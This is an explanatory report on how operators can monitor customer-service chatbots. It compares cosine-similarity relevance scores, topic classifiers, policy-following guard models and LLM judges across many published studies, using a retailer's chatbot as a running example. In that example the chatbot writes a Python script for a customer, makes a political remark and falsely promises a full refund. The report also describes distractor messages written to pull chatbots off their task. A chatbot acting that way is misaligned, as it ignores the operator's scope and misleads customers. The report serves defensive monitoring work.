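Their own results show how much the choice of model matters. Across seven combinations of language model and embedding model, the mean relevance score ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 on questions for which the software had found the right passage. Even with the same language model throughout, the mean was 0.55 with one embedding model and 0.90 with another. A threshold of 0.6 would flag most replies in the first case and almost none in the second. (The embedding model also chose the passages, so the replies were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain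 such a large gap.)

The score hardly changed when the software found the wrong passage. In one typical setup, it fell from 0.78 to 0.74, while a measure of factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.24. The score is meant to measure only relevance, and a false answer can still address the question. A retailer therefore couldn't use the score to find wrong answers about its returns policy.

Roychowdhury and colleagues conclude that answer relevance is relatively unreliable and recommend two other Ragas metrics, factual correctness and faithfulness. Factual correctness compares a reply with an expert's answer, so it can't be used on replies to new customer questions. Faithfulness measures how far the retrieved passages support the reply's statements, and a live service can compute it if it keeps those passages. Experts judged 74% of the basic model's replies with faithfulness scores above 0.7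 to be correct.

### A railway assistant with two cut-offs

Despite these problems, engineers build guardrails with cosine similarity. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers consult three long technical specifications for European railways. Early testers asked for protection against questions outside the railway domain, so the team added two checks. Both use the passages that the software retrieves from the specifications, and neither compares the question with the answer.

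The first check runs before the model writes a reply. It computes the cosine similarity between the question and each retrieved passage, and if the average is below 0.3, the assistant shows a standard message instead of an answer. The second check compares the model's reply with the same passages and rejects it if the average similarity is below 0.5. The team chose both thresholds after a testing phase. The second threshold is probably higher because a reply that draws on a passage tends to repeat its wording, whereas a question may share only a few terms with it.

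The first check could stop the retailer's chatbot from answering an off-topic request, which question–answer similarity can't do. A request for a Python script has little in common with any passage about returns or warranties, so its average would probably be low and the chatbot would never write the script.

The first check depends heavily on how well the software retrieves passages. If it finds the wrong ones, a good question can score below the threshold. Russo and colleagues see this as partly an advantage because the check also reveals retrieval problems, but the user still gets no answer. In the first round of testing, which used 108 questions, the five testers reported that the standard message sometimes appeared when it shouldn't have. After the team improved the retrieval method and rewrote the system prompt, the testers noticed a clear improvement in the second round.

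Averaging can cause the same mistake even when one of the passages is right. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's chatbot about returning a kettle, and the software retrieves three passages with similarities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. The first passage contains the answer, but the average is 0.28, so a cut-off of 0.3 would reject the question. Using the highest similarity would let the question through, but a single misleading passage could also let through an off-topic one. Russo and colleagues don't report how many questions or replies either check wrongly rejected. They chose their two cut-offs for one set of documents, so the retailer would have to test its own.

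## What can a similarity score not tell us about an answer?

A similarity score doesn't show whether the operator wants its chatbot to answer the question. The Python script in the retailer's logs should score high because it is what the customer asked for. The same request and reply would get the same score in a programming school's logs, where the reply would be fine. A different threshold or a better embedding model can't fix this, because neither the request nor the reply contains the operator's rules.

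A correct refusal would probably score worse, as it does with Ragas. If the retailer's staff read the lowest-scoring replies to off-topic requests first, they would mostly be reading correct refusals.

### True and false answers

A false answer can score as well as a true one. The promise of a full refund shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the customer's message, and so does an honest explanation that the retailer doesn't give such refunds.

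Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, studied chatbots that answer from retrieved documents and tested whether embeddings can detect unfaithful replies, which are those the documents don't support. The embedding score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the reply and any of the documents, so a high score is a sign that the reply is unfaithful. Sinha averaged it with two related scores, one from a model that judges whether one text follows from another and one from matching individual words.

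Sinha ranked several hundred unfaithful replies by score and set the threshold at a value that about 95% of them exceeded. This method, called conformal prediction, gives a predictable recall on new data of the same kind. It gives no guarantee about false alarms, so the interesting result is how many faithful replies the check flags.

Sinha first made unfaithful replies by swapping answers between different questions on the same broad topic. The scores of the faithful and swapped replies didn't overlap. The next test used HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. These are much closer to the truth than the swapped replies.

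| Check and data | Unfaithful replies flagged (recall) | Faithful replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| Combined score, HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| Combined score, HaluEval, lower recall | about 67% | about 78% |
| Language-model judge, HaluEval | 67% | 7% |

At about 95% recall, the check flagged every faithful reply in HaluEval, which makes it useless. Cosine similarity alone did no better, whether Sinha used bge-base-en-v1.5 (LLM Guard's default model) or a newer model from OpenAI. The fairest comparison with the judge is at the same recall, 67%. There the combined score wrongly flagged 78% of the faithful replies, which is worse than chance, because flagging 67% of all replies at random would wrongly flag only 67% of the faithful ones.

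If 50 of the retailer's 1,000 replies were false and these rates held, each check would catch about 34 of them. The judge would also flag about 67 true replies, and the combined score would flag about 741.

The contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. Sinha worked alone and tested the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, on only 200 examples. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, and an appendix gives the rate as 11%. On two other collections, the combined score wrongly flagged 88% and 50% of the faithful texts, but the first figure is based on only 65 texts and the second on about 19 faithful ones. Sinha also compared replies with source documents, whereas LangKit and LLM Guard compare them with the question.

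In one test of question–answer similarity, Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. Cosine similarity had a ROC-AUC of 0.365, so a randomly chosen false answer scored higher than a randomly chosen true one nearly two times in three. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more cautious and the false ones short and confident.

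Sinha's reply–document score failed completely on HaluEval, but Marín's question–answer score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.941 there. It isn't clear why the results differ so much, though the false answers in HaluEval may be part of the reason. Marín argues that when a model is asked to write something false, the text can carry traces of that request. With one embedding model, the true and false answers to the same question were hardly alike, with an average similarity of only 0.11.

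Marín therefore had someone without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, and paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. Across four embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity therefore carries some information about correctness, but one person wrote all the wrong answers, and a live service doesn't have a correct answer to compare with.

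The correct answer was closer in 88% of pairs on subjects where the wrong answers used words from a related field, but in only 57% on technical subjects where answers follow a fixed pattern. A reply that gives the wrong returns period is more like the second case, since "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" are almost the same sentence.

Counting shared words instead of comparing embeddings helps somewhat in telling faithful answers from false ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured what share of the word sequences in answers to financial questions also appear in the source. The median was 54.5% for faithful answers and 33.8% for false ones. But a single threshold would still flag many faithful answers that paraphrase the source loosely.

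### Yes and no

"You can return a used kettle" and "You can't return a used kettle" give a customer opposite instructions, but embedding models tend to score such sentences as similar. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example based on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated a paraphrase of it 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The model bge-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase 0.88 and a plain denial of the original sentence 0.96. Eight of the nine models in the example scored the denial above the paraphrase, and the other scored them equally.

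Cao then used a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Software negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the pair as very different, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged across models. This is reasonable, because a negation stays on the same topic. But the negation was also closer in 51.57% of cases when people had rated the pair as roughly equivalent in meaning, and in about 23% when they had rated it as nearly identical.

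*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in MPNet, another embedding model. MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

They also used NevIR, a search test in which each item has two contrasting queries and two documents. A model passes an item only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing would pass 25% of the items, and MPNet passed 8.1%. MPNet probably did worse than guessing because a model that largely ignores negation tends to rank the same document first both times.

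Truong and colleagues then retrained MPNet on negated and hedged sentences. Its NevIR result rose to 40.6%, and the similarity with the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39. But the retrained model did worse on some other tasks. Its average score on general document retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8, a serious drawback for an operator who uses the same model to find passages for the chatbot.

This weakness does little harm if the score is only meant to measure relevance. When a customer asks whether they can return a used kettle, "yes" and "no" both address the question, so both should score well. The weakness matters when someone treats a high score as evidence that the reply matches the returns policy.

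### Why 0.7 has no fixed meaning

The Ericsson study showed that scores vary with the embedding model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some models. They studied simple recommendation models, which learn a list of numbers for each customer and each product. The dot product of a customer's list and a product's list predicts how interested the customer will be in the product. With one common training method, many different sets of lists give exactly the same predictions.

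For example, suppose a model represents a kettle as (3, 1) and a toaster as (3, -1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Now suppose we divide every product's first number by 3 and multiply every customer's first number by 3. The kettle moves to (1, 1), and a customer at (1, 2) moves to (3, 2). Their dot product is still 5, and every other prediction also stays the same. But the toaster moves to (1, -1), so its cosine similarity with the kettle is now 0. Both versions of the model fit the data equally well, and nothing in the training favours 0.8 over 0.

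A second common training method limits the size of the customers' and products' numbers separately, which removes this freedom. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep models, the kind that produce text embeddings, but they didn't test any. One remedy they suggest is to train a model on cosine similarity itself, as developers of text embedding models commonly do.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with 18 other formulas on 19 models and seven collections of sentence pairs to see when cosine works. The results depended on whether a model's embeddings spread out in many directions or crowd along a few. When one direction dominates, all the embeddings point roughly the same way, so their cosine scores barely differ.

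The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by an average of only 0.001 on the ten well-spread models, but by 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. Most of the crowded models were ordinary language models not specifically trained to compare texts. Removing the ten dominant directions from these models raised cosine's average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions did little to close the gap between cosine and the alternatives.

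The table shows four of the models. The last column gives the share of all variation in the most variable position in the list. Parupudi counts a model as crowded if this share is above 1%.

| Model | Average cosine of random sentence pairs | Variation in one position |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| BGE-base | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 41% |

LangKit's default model is a version of the first model and LLM Guard's is a version of the second, so cosine is a sensible formula for both tools. But Parupudi tested short, mostly English sentence pairs, not customers' questions and chatbots' answers.

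A model that ranks pairs well can also have a misleading scale. E5-large is well spread, but it gives random sentences an average similarity of 0.70. Cao found that the E5 models scored pairs between 0.6 and 1 even when people had rated them as dissimilar. With such a model, LLM Guard's sample threshold of 0.5 would let almost any reply through. Before choosing a threshold, the retailer could pair a few hundred questions from its logs with answers to other questions and see what scores they get.

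### Good replies with low scores

Differences in length can make a good reply look irrelevant. *DelucionQA* (2023), a study of false answers in specialised question answering, points out that a short sentence can score low against a longer one that contains most of it, because the longer one adds so much other information. An answer such as "30 days" can therefore get a low similarity score, as it can with Ragas, especially if the customer's message about the kettle was long.

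Clarifying questions can also score low. If a customer writes that their new kettle never came, the chatbot may have to ask for an order number. The customer sends eight digits, and the chatbot replies with a delivery day. Both of the chatbot's replies are right, although neither has much in common with the message just before it. Embedding the last few messages together would give the software more to compare, but a long history could also hide a poor final reply.

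The most serious false alarm would be blocking the helpline message. That reply may score high if the customer wrote mostly about their distress, but low if they wrote mostly about the cancelled order. A guardrail with a relevance threshold could therefore block it just because the customer wrote a lot about the order.

### Conversations that drift

A conversation can move off topic so gradually that every reply closely matches the message before it. A customer asks how to return a coffee machine, then which beans suit a new one, then where those beans grow, and finally what the chatbot thinks of that country's government. If the chatbot answers each question directly, the similarity score may stay high throughout.

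Small angles between embeddings can add up. Suppose each message's embedding is 20 degrees from the previous one, always turning in the same direction. Neighbouring messages then have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but after four steps the latest message is 80 degrees from the first, and their cosine similarity is only 0.17.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found that language models drifted during 20-turn debates on subjects such as zoos and school uniforms. The similarity between a model's consecutive messages stayed flat or fell, while the distance from the opening subject kept growing. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation itself, and a Gemini model then did the same. Real customers would probably bring a chatbot back to their order sooner, so we can't use these debates to estimate how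 often a shop's conversations drift.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a small model rewrite a sentence 50 times, instructing it each time to preserve the meaning. On a scale adjusted to match people's ratings, each version had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 with the previous one, but similarity to the original settled near 0.75, at least for this one sentence. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift in conversations, measured as the difference between a model's behaviour and that of a reference model, did not grow without limit.

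A monitor can detect drift by comparing every reply with a fixed text, called an anchor. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026) describes a test that used the first two turns of each dialogue as the anchor and added noise to some later turns. Distance from the anchor distinguished the noisy turns from the clean ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.828. But the clean turns were also far from the anchor, with an average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.70, versus 0.88 for the noisy ones. A strict threshold would therefore flag many ordinary turns.

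The opening of a conversation is also a questionable anchor for a shop. A customer who asks about a late parcel and then a warranty moves away from the anchor but stays in scope, while one who asks for Python code throughout stays close to it but is never in scope. Descriptions of the retailer's three permitted subjects would be better anchors. Even with a good anchor, similarity is a weak measure of tone. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a collection of conversations in which the tone of the responses changes over several turns, similarity to the first response still averaged 0.89.

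### Faults that a low score can reveal

Similarity is better at detecting cruder faults, such as a software bug that sends each customer a reply meant for someone else. Sinha's swapped answers resemble this case. Such a bug should sharply reduce the similarity between questions and answers, although the drop would be smaller in a shop where many customers ask nearly the same thing.

A broken search system can have a similar effect. If it retrieves the same dishwasher manual for every question and the chatbot relies on it, customers asking about parcels will get replies with little relevant content. A subtler retrieval error may leave the score almost unchanged, as in the Ericsson study. Garbled output, such as a reply that turns into a long string of random characters, should score low in most cases.

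Detecting these faults doesn't require a judge, and calculating a cosine for every reply takes very little compute. If the retailer's staff read the 20 lowest-scoring replies each day, they would have a good chance of noticing such a fault early, though on most days they would mainly find refusals and requests for order numbers.

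## How can a monitor decide whether a message is on an allowed topic?

Unlike a similarity score, a topic check needs a description of the subjects the operator allows. This can be a few sample questions, a list of topic names, the system prompt or a policy written for the check. Methods range from comparing embeddings, which takes very little compute, to asking a large language model whether the message is on an allowed topic. Methods that use more compute can usually follow more detailed instructions.

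Researchers have mostly tested these methods on users' messages, although a reply can stray even when the message doesn't.

### Sample questions and topic names

The method that needs the least extra computation uses the same embeddings as question–answer similarity. The retailer's staff write, say, ten typical questions about each of the three permitted subjects, and the software embeds them once. It then compares every new message with all 30 and flags the message if the closest sample is too far away. A variant called k-nearest neighbours also stores samples of off-topic messages. It finds the few samples closest to the new message and classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic according to what most of them are.

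A message such as "Write a Python script that tracks my parcel" is difficult for both versions, because it mentions a parcel, as many permitted questions do. Adding a sample about Python would help with this message, but nobody can write samples for every subject a customer might bring up.

Zero-shot classification uses a model that has had no training on the retailer's particular labels and needs only the names of the topics. One common type turns each label into a statement, such as "This text is about returns", and estimates how strongly the message supports it. The retailer can add or change a label in seconds.

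A classifier that must choose from orders, returns and warranties will put a request for a poem under one of them. The list therefore needs a label for everything else, or the software needs a minimum score for accepting a label. One-word labels can also be ambiguous. For example, the classifier might put a request for help with a tax return under "returns". A fuller label, such as "sending back a product bought from this shop", would make this mistake less likely.

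### Classifiers that read the system prompt

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) wanted a check that would work for many chatbots, including new ones that had no users and so no logs. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained two classifiers that each read a chatbot's system prompt together with a user's message and estimate the probability that the message is off-topic for that chatbot.

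The team had no real messages to learn from, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them on-topic and half off-topic. They varied the chatbot's field, the length of the messages and the random words in GPT-4o's instructions. They also included very short messages and messages in several languages.

One of the classifiers is a bi-encoder, which embeds the system prompt and the message separately and then compares the embeddings using additional trained layers. The other is a cross-encoder, which reads both texts as a single sequence and can relate any word in the message to any word in the system prompt. Both are small compared with typical language models. On a Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, they took 27 and 31 milliseconds per pair of prompt and message.

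The team compared them with simpler methods on 17,201 pairs held back from training. The last column of the table can be calculated from the precision and recall, assuming exactly half the messages were off-topic.

| Method | Precision | Recall | On-topic messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of system prompt and message | 0.97 | 0.42 | about 1% |
| Nearest neighbours, six samples | 0.94 | 0.63 | about 4% |
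| Cross-encoder before training | 0.53 | 0.93 | about 82% |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 0.95 | 0.99 | about 5% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | about 1% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 1% |

Cosine similarity rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed 58% of the off-topic messages, partly because of where the threshold was set. Its ROC-AUC was 0.89, so it ranked the messages fairly well, and a threshold that flagged more messages would have caught more of the off-topic ones but raised more false alarms.

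The two cross-encoder rows show how much the training helped. Both start from the same model, which originally learned to rate how similar two sentences are. Without further training, it flagged most of the on-topic messages, presumably because a question rarely resembles a system prompt even when the chatbot should answer it. GPT-4o mini did almost as well as the trained cross-encoder without any special training, though it wrongly flagged about five times as many on-topic messages.

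GPT-4o wrote both the training messages and the test messages, which is a large caveat to these results. Chua and colleagues also tried messages by other language models. On those from Llama 3.1, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder, which is still high.

They then paired harmful requests from three existing collections with randomly chosen system prompts. The bi-encoder flagged 86% to 99% of the requests as off-topic, and the cross-encoder flagged 74% to 83%. The cross-encoder had done slightly better on GPT-4o's messages, so an operator choosing on that evidence alone would have picked the model that did worse on unfamiliar requests.

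A topic classifier that flags harmful requests will probably also flag the message from the customer in distress, so the retailer's guardrail needs a separate check for such messages that runs first and overrides the classifier.

GovTech has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues recommend collecting and labelling real messages once a chatbot is live, then retraining the classifier on them. They note that the method makes little sense for a chatbot that may discuss anything. They have also not yet extended it to whole conversations, which matters because a message such as "Does that apply to the red one too?" has no clear topic without the messages before it.

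### A test on a bank's real messages

Tests on real messages are rare, and one had much weaker results. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built a topic check for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management service. The check serves only that chatbot and learns its scope from examples, whereas GovTech's classifiers can read any system prompt.

The training set combined 250 real, harmless messages with 250 off-topic ones invented by a language model. To make the invented messages realistic, a second model was given pairs of one real and one invented message, guessed which was which and explained its guess. The explanations were then used to rewrite the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeated.

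The researchers used this data to train Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model with about a billion parameters, and a classifier built on a Nomic embedding model. They tested both on 200 real messages that people had labelled, 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. They compared the results with those of Gemma without this training and GPT-5.2, which received written instructions.

The paper's main measure is macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding off-topic messages and one for finding on-topic messages. A check therefore can't score well by ignoring the smaller group. The paper doesn't give the counts in the last two columns, but they are roughly the only ones that fit both its macro F1 and accuracy figures.

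| Check | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic messages caught (of 46) | On-topic messages wrongly flagged (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma-3-1B | 0.66 | 76% | about 22 | about 24 |
| Trained Nomic classifier | 0.54 | 73% | about 9 | about 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 72% | about 2 | about 12 |
| Untrained Gemma-3-1B | 0.44 | 77% | 0 | 0 |

Calling every message on-topic would be right for 154 of the 200 (77%), and no method was more accurate. The untrained Gemma had the same accuracy, apparently because it called every message on-topic. The trained Gemma is still the most useful of the four because it found nearly half of the off-topic messages. But about half of its flags were false alarms, and that proportion would be higher in a service where off-topic messages are rarer.

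GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence of how well a good judge can perform. Another language model wrote its instructions, because the researchers didn't want skilful prompt writing to favour any of the systems. That is a reasonable way to run a comparison, but an operator would normally write the policy by hand, try it on some real messages and correct it. GPT-5.2 found only 2 of the 46 off-topic messages, which suggests that its instructions defined "off-topic" differently from the people who labelled the messages.

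The training data may explain some of the trained Gemma's misses. All its on-topic examples were real and all its off-topic examples were invented, so it may have partly learned to recognise invented text, which wouldn't help it catch real off-topic messages. The cycle of guessing and rewriting should reduce this problem, and it seemed to help. When the researchers instead trained Gemma on invented messages from a single pass, its macro F1 was only 0.45.

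Several things could explain why these scores are lower than GovTech's near-perfect ones, since the two studies used different models, chatbots and amounts of training data. Testing the same models on both artificial and real messages is a fairer way to measure the effect of artificial ones.

### Distractors by machines and by people

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA researchers built to teach language models to stay on topic. The researchers had language models invent 540 scenarios, such as booking a dental appointment, in nine fields including health, banking and travel. For each scenario, the models then wrote detailed instructions for a chatbot, two conversations that followed the instructions, and several distractors for each conversation. A distractor is a user message that tries to lead the chatbot away from its task.

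The researchers kept the banking conversations for testing. They asked two experts in dialogue systems to write 100 distractors for 20 of these conversations. The table shows the share of distractors that each model declined to answer. The 43B model is an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters.

| Model | GPT-4's distractors declined | Experts' distractors declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 53% |
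| Mixtral | 47% | 5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before training on the dataset | 23% | 10% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4's version | 99% | 75% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's version | 100% | 95% |

Every model did worse on the experts' distractors. The model in the last row had the smallest drop, but it also declined more messages that it should have answered. Its precision on the experts' set was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the model in the row above.

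The scoring probably favors the trained models. The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "related to the scenario", which come from the stock refusal that the trained models had memorized. An untrained model that politely changed the subject in its own words could count as a failure. But this bias doesn't explain why the trained models also did worse with the experts' distractors.

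Sreedhar and colleagues examined why those distractors were harder. Two thirds of GPT-4's distractors left the chatbot's main subject, compared with one third of the experts'. The experts more often broke another kind of instruction, such as a rule about tone or an explicit ban. Their distractors also had a higher cosine similarity with the message before them. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot whose only job is to book flights has just confirmed one to Miami. A request for a good book abruptly changes the subject, while a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural follow-up, even though it is also outside the chatbot's job.

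The retailer's customers will often ask questions of the second kind. Someone returning a coffee machine may ask which model to buy instead, but the system prompt allows only orders, returns and warranties. Before testing any check, the staff need to decide whether that question is in scope and include many borderline messages like it in the test set.

NVIDIA later used the Mixtral version of the dataset to adapt Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, into a topic-control model that only classifies messages. It reads the operator's rules and the conversation so far, and labels the user's last message "on-topic" or "off-topic". In the sample on its model card, the rules require a polite tone and forbid talk of travel, and the model labels a question about Barcelona's most popular beach as off-topic. Because it reads the earlier messages, it should classify questions like the one about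 "the red one" more accurately.

The instructions in NVIDIA's *Topic Control* tell the model to act as a guardrail on the user's message. The operator writes the rules in ordinary sentences, and the software adds the instruction to answer with one of the two labels. One set of sample rules also requires the chatbot's responses to be professional and accurate, but the check can't enforce this because it runs before there is a response. An operator who copies the sample may therefore think it covers more than it does.

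### Guard models that follow a written policy

An operator may want to restrict more than the topic. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a family of guard models, which are language models that check other models' conversations for violations. Earlier guard models mostly check for a fixed list of harms, such as violence or hate speech. DynaGuard instead checks the chatbot's replies against any policy the operator writes, and can generate an explanation of which rule a reply broke.

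Some of its training rules ban discussing religion or giving discounts, and one allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. A model that is given the retailer's refund rules and can apply them could catch the false refund promise, which every topic classifier would pass.

The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000 and combined these into 40,000 policies. Other language models wrote conversations that followed or broke the policies. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. An operator who uses a language model as a judge can do the same, though this multiplies the number of calls.

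The test set, DynaBench, contains 543 conversations with rules that don't appear in the training data. People planned every policy and violation, and language models helped with the writing. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored an F1 of 73.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini at 70.1%. LlamaGuard3, Meta's guard model trained on a fixed list of harms, scored only 13.1%, even though the researchers added a custom category for policy violations.

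DynaGuard's explanations can help a model repair its reply. In one experiment, a small model called Ministral-8B used them to try again whenever DynaGuard found that it had broken an instruction. The share of instructions it followed rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. For the retailer, a second attempt without the political remark would be better than a blocked reply.

A year later, Feng, Ding and colleagues (*AdaGuard*, 2026) retested DynaGuard alongside newer models and one of their own. They also built a second test, AdaptiveSafety, from records of AI agents that use tools such as email. Some examples share the same record and differ only in the policy, so a model can't succeed just by recognising suspicious behaviour.

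| Model | DynaBench precision | DynaBench recall | DynaBench F1 | AdaptiveSafety F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 75% | 81% | 80% |
| Jev | 93% | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80% | 81% | 81% | 70% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 88% | 69% | 77% | 67% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 77% | 75% | 76% | 89% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 48% | 22% | 30% | 40% |

Jev is a commercial model that gives a separate probability for each rule. The two specialised models, DynaGuard and AdaGuard, each beat the other on the test built by its own developers, so either one will probably do somewhat worse on the retailer's policy than on that test. A model can also accept a custom policy but apply it poorly. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that lets users write a policy into its instructions, but the model missed more than three quarters of the violations in DynaBench.

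GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.83 on DynaBench and 0.45 on JPMorgan's messages. Part of the difference is probably because the model had clear, carefully planned rules in DynaBench and machine-written instructions in JPMorgan's test. DynaBench also has about as many violations as acceptable conversations, and many of its rules have nothing to do with topics, so the retailer can't use its scores to judge how well a model would recognise off-topic replies.

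Operators can also use several other guard models. *PAM* (2025) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies rules that developers write and outputs its reasoning. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained partly on the CantTalkAboutThis data to apply custom policies. It rates the user's message and the reply separately, so it can distinguish a Python request that the chatbot refused from one that it fulfilled. Its F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 on custom policies in four areas, including finance and tax. Checks averaged about 33 milliseconds on a much more powerful processor than GovTech's.

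Evidence is mixed on whether a guard model should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that models scored 3–4% higher on custom policies when they did. With Nemotron 3.5, reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on a policy for film. Reasoning also takes longer, so it suits a monitor better than a guardrail.

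### A general model as judge

The last option is to give a general-purpose language model the policy and ask whether a message complies. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers such a judge for "topic relevancy" as one of its *template evaluations*, and operators can change any part of it. *Building an LLM evaluation framework*, by Sobolik and Subramanian, gives a sample prompt for an airline's chatbot. The prompt lists permitted subjects such as prices, refunds and visas, and the judge passes a reply only if it "contains only information relevant to the airline".

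The word "only" is useful, because it tells the judge to fail a mostly good reply that contains an off-topic remark. Taken literally, it would also fail the helpline message. The retailer could adapt the prompt like this:

> List every subject on which the reply gives information or an opinion. Fail the reply if any of them is outside orders, returns and warranties. Pass greetings, refusals and directions to emergency help.

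With these instructions, a competent judge should fail the Python script and the political remark and pass the helpline message. It should also pass the insult and the false refund promise, since both stay in scope. The retailer could add rules about refunds and manners, preferably with a separate verdict on each, so that it can tell which kind of failure is becoming more common when the failure rate rises.

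The amount of detail in the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested rules meant to stop coding assistants from leaking confidential data. A model classified 96.8% of 927 prompts correctly when given a policy written in ordinary language, but only 64.6% when given a one-line instruction. A long but irrelevant prompt did no better, at 61.4%, so the benefit came from the policy's content rather than its length. Leaking data is a different problem from straying off topic, but "flag off-topic replies" is just as short an instruction, and it doesn't specify whether the retailer would allow coffee machine recommendations.

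The judge in that study took 669 milliseconds for a typical prompt, and about one prompt in 20 took more than 2.4 seconds. Customers would notice that delay if the judge were a guardrail, but it doesn't matter for a monitor. To save money, the retailer could run a small classifier on every message and send the judge only the uncertain cases. Chua and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with a fast embedding check first and a cross-encoder for messages the first check can't settle.

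### Allowed subjects or denied subjects?

Most of these checks start from the subjects that the operator allows, but operators of Amazon Bedrock guardrails list denied topics for the guardrail to look for. Bedrock is a service for building applications on language models, offered by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* limits each topic's definition to 200 characters and accepts only the type "DENY". According to AWS's *GuardrailTopicPolicy*, a list can contain at most 30 topics. Operators can add up to five sample phrases for each topic and choose whether the guardrail also examines replies, as AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* explains.

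A list of denied subjects catches only what someone thought of in advance. The retailer would probably include politics and might include programming. Glean's chatbot told a reporter how much vodka to buy for a party, and few operators would think to ban that kind of advice. A list of allowed subjects rules out all three without having to name them.

An allowed list causes more false alarms than a denied list. Customers say thank you, complain about the delivery driver and ask whether the shop opens on Sundays. None of these messages is strictly about orders, returns or warranties, yet a shop would want its chatbot to respond. A denied list would let them all through, but it would also let the helpline message through unless the retailer had defined a denied subject, such as medical advice, broadly enough to include it.

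The retailer can use both a denied list and an allowed list. A short denied list suits a guardrail, because a reply about party politics is clearly a failure and blocking it will rarely annoy a customer. An allowed list suits a monitor, where a false alarm takes only a few seconds of staff time. Staff can also learn from the flagged messages which legitimate subjects they forgot to allow. Explicit bans are especially worth testing for subjects close to the business, where chatbots' own refusals are least reliable.

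### Checking the reply as well as the message

The customer who got the political remark had asked how to return a toaster. Any check that reads only the customer's message will correctly judge it on-topic and let the conversation continue. Neither a better model nor a stricter threshold can help, because the chatbot hasn't written the remark yet. GovTech's classifiers, JPMorgan's check and NVIDIA's topic-control model all have this limitation, at least as their developers use them.

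Checking messages can stop the chatbot from spending time and money on off-topic requests, such as writing a Python script, and shows the retailer what people try to use the chatbot for. But the number of off-topic messages only describes what customers do. To find out how the chatbot behaves, the retailer has to combine the result of the message check with a check of the reply.

| | Reply stays in scope | Reply is off-topic |
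|---|---|---|
| **Message in scope** | Normal service, such as the answer about the kettle | The political remark |
| **Message off-topic** | A polite refusal to write a poem | The Python script, but also the helpline message |

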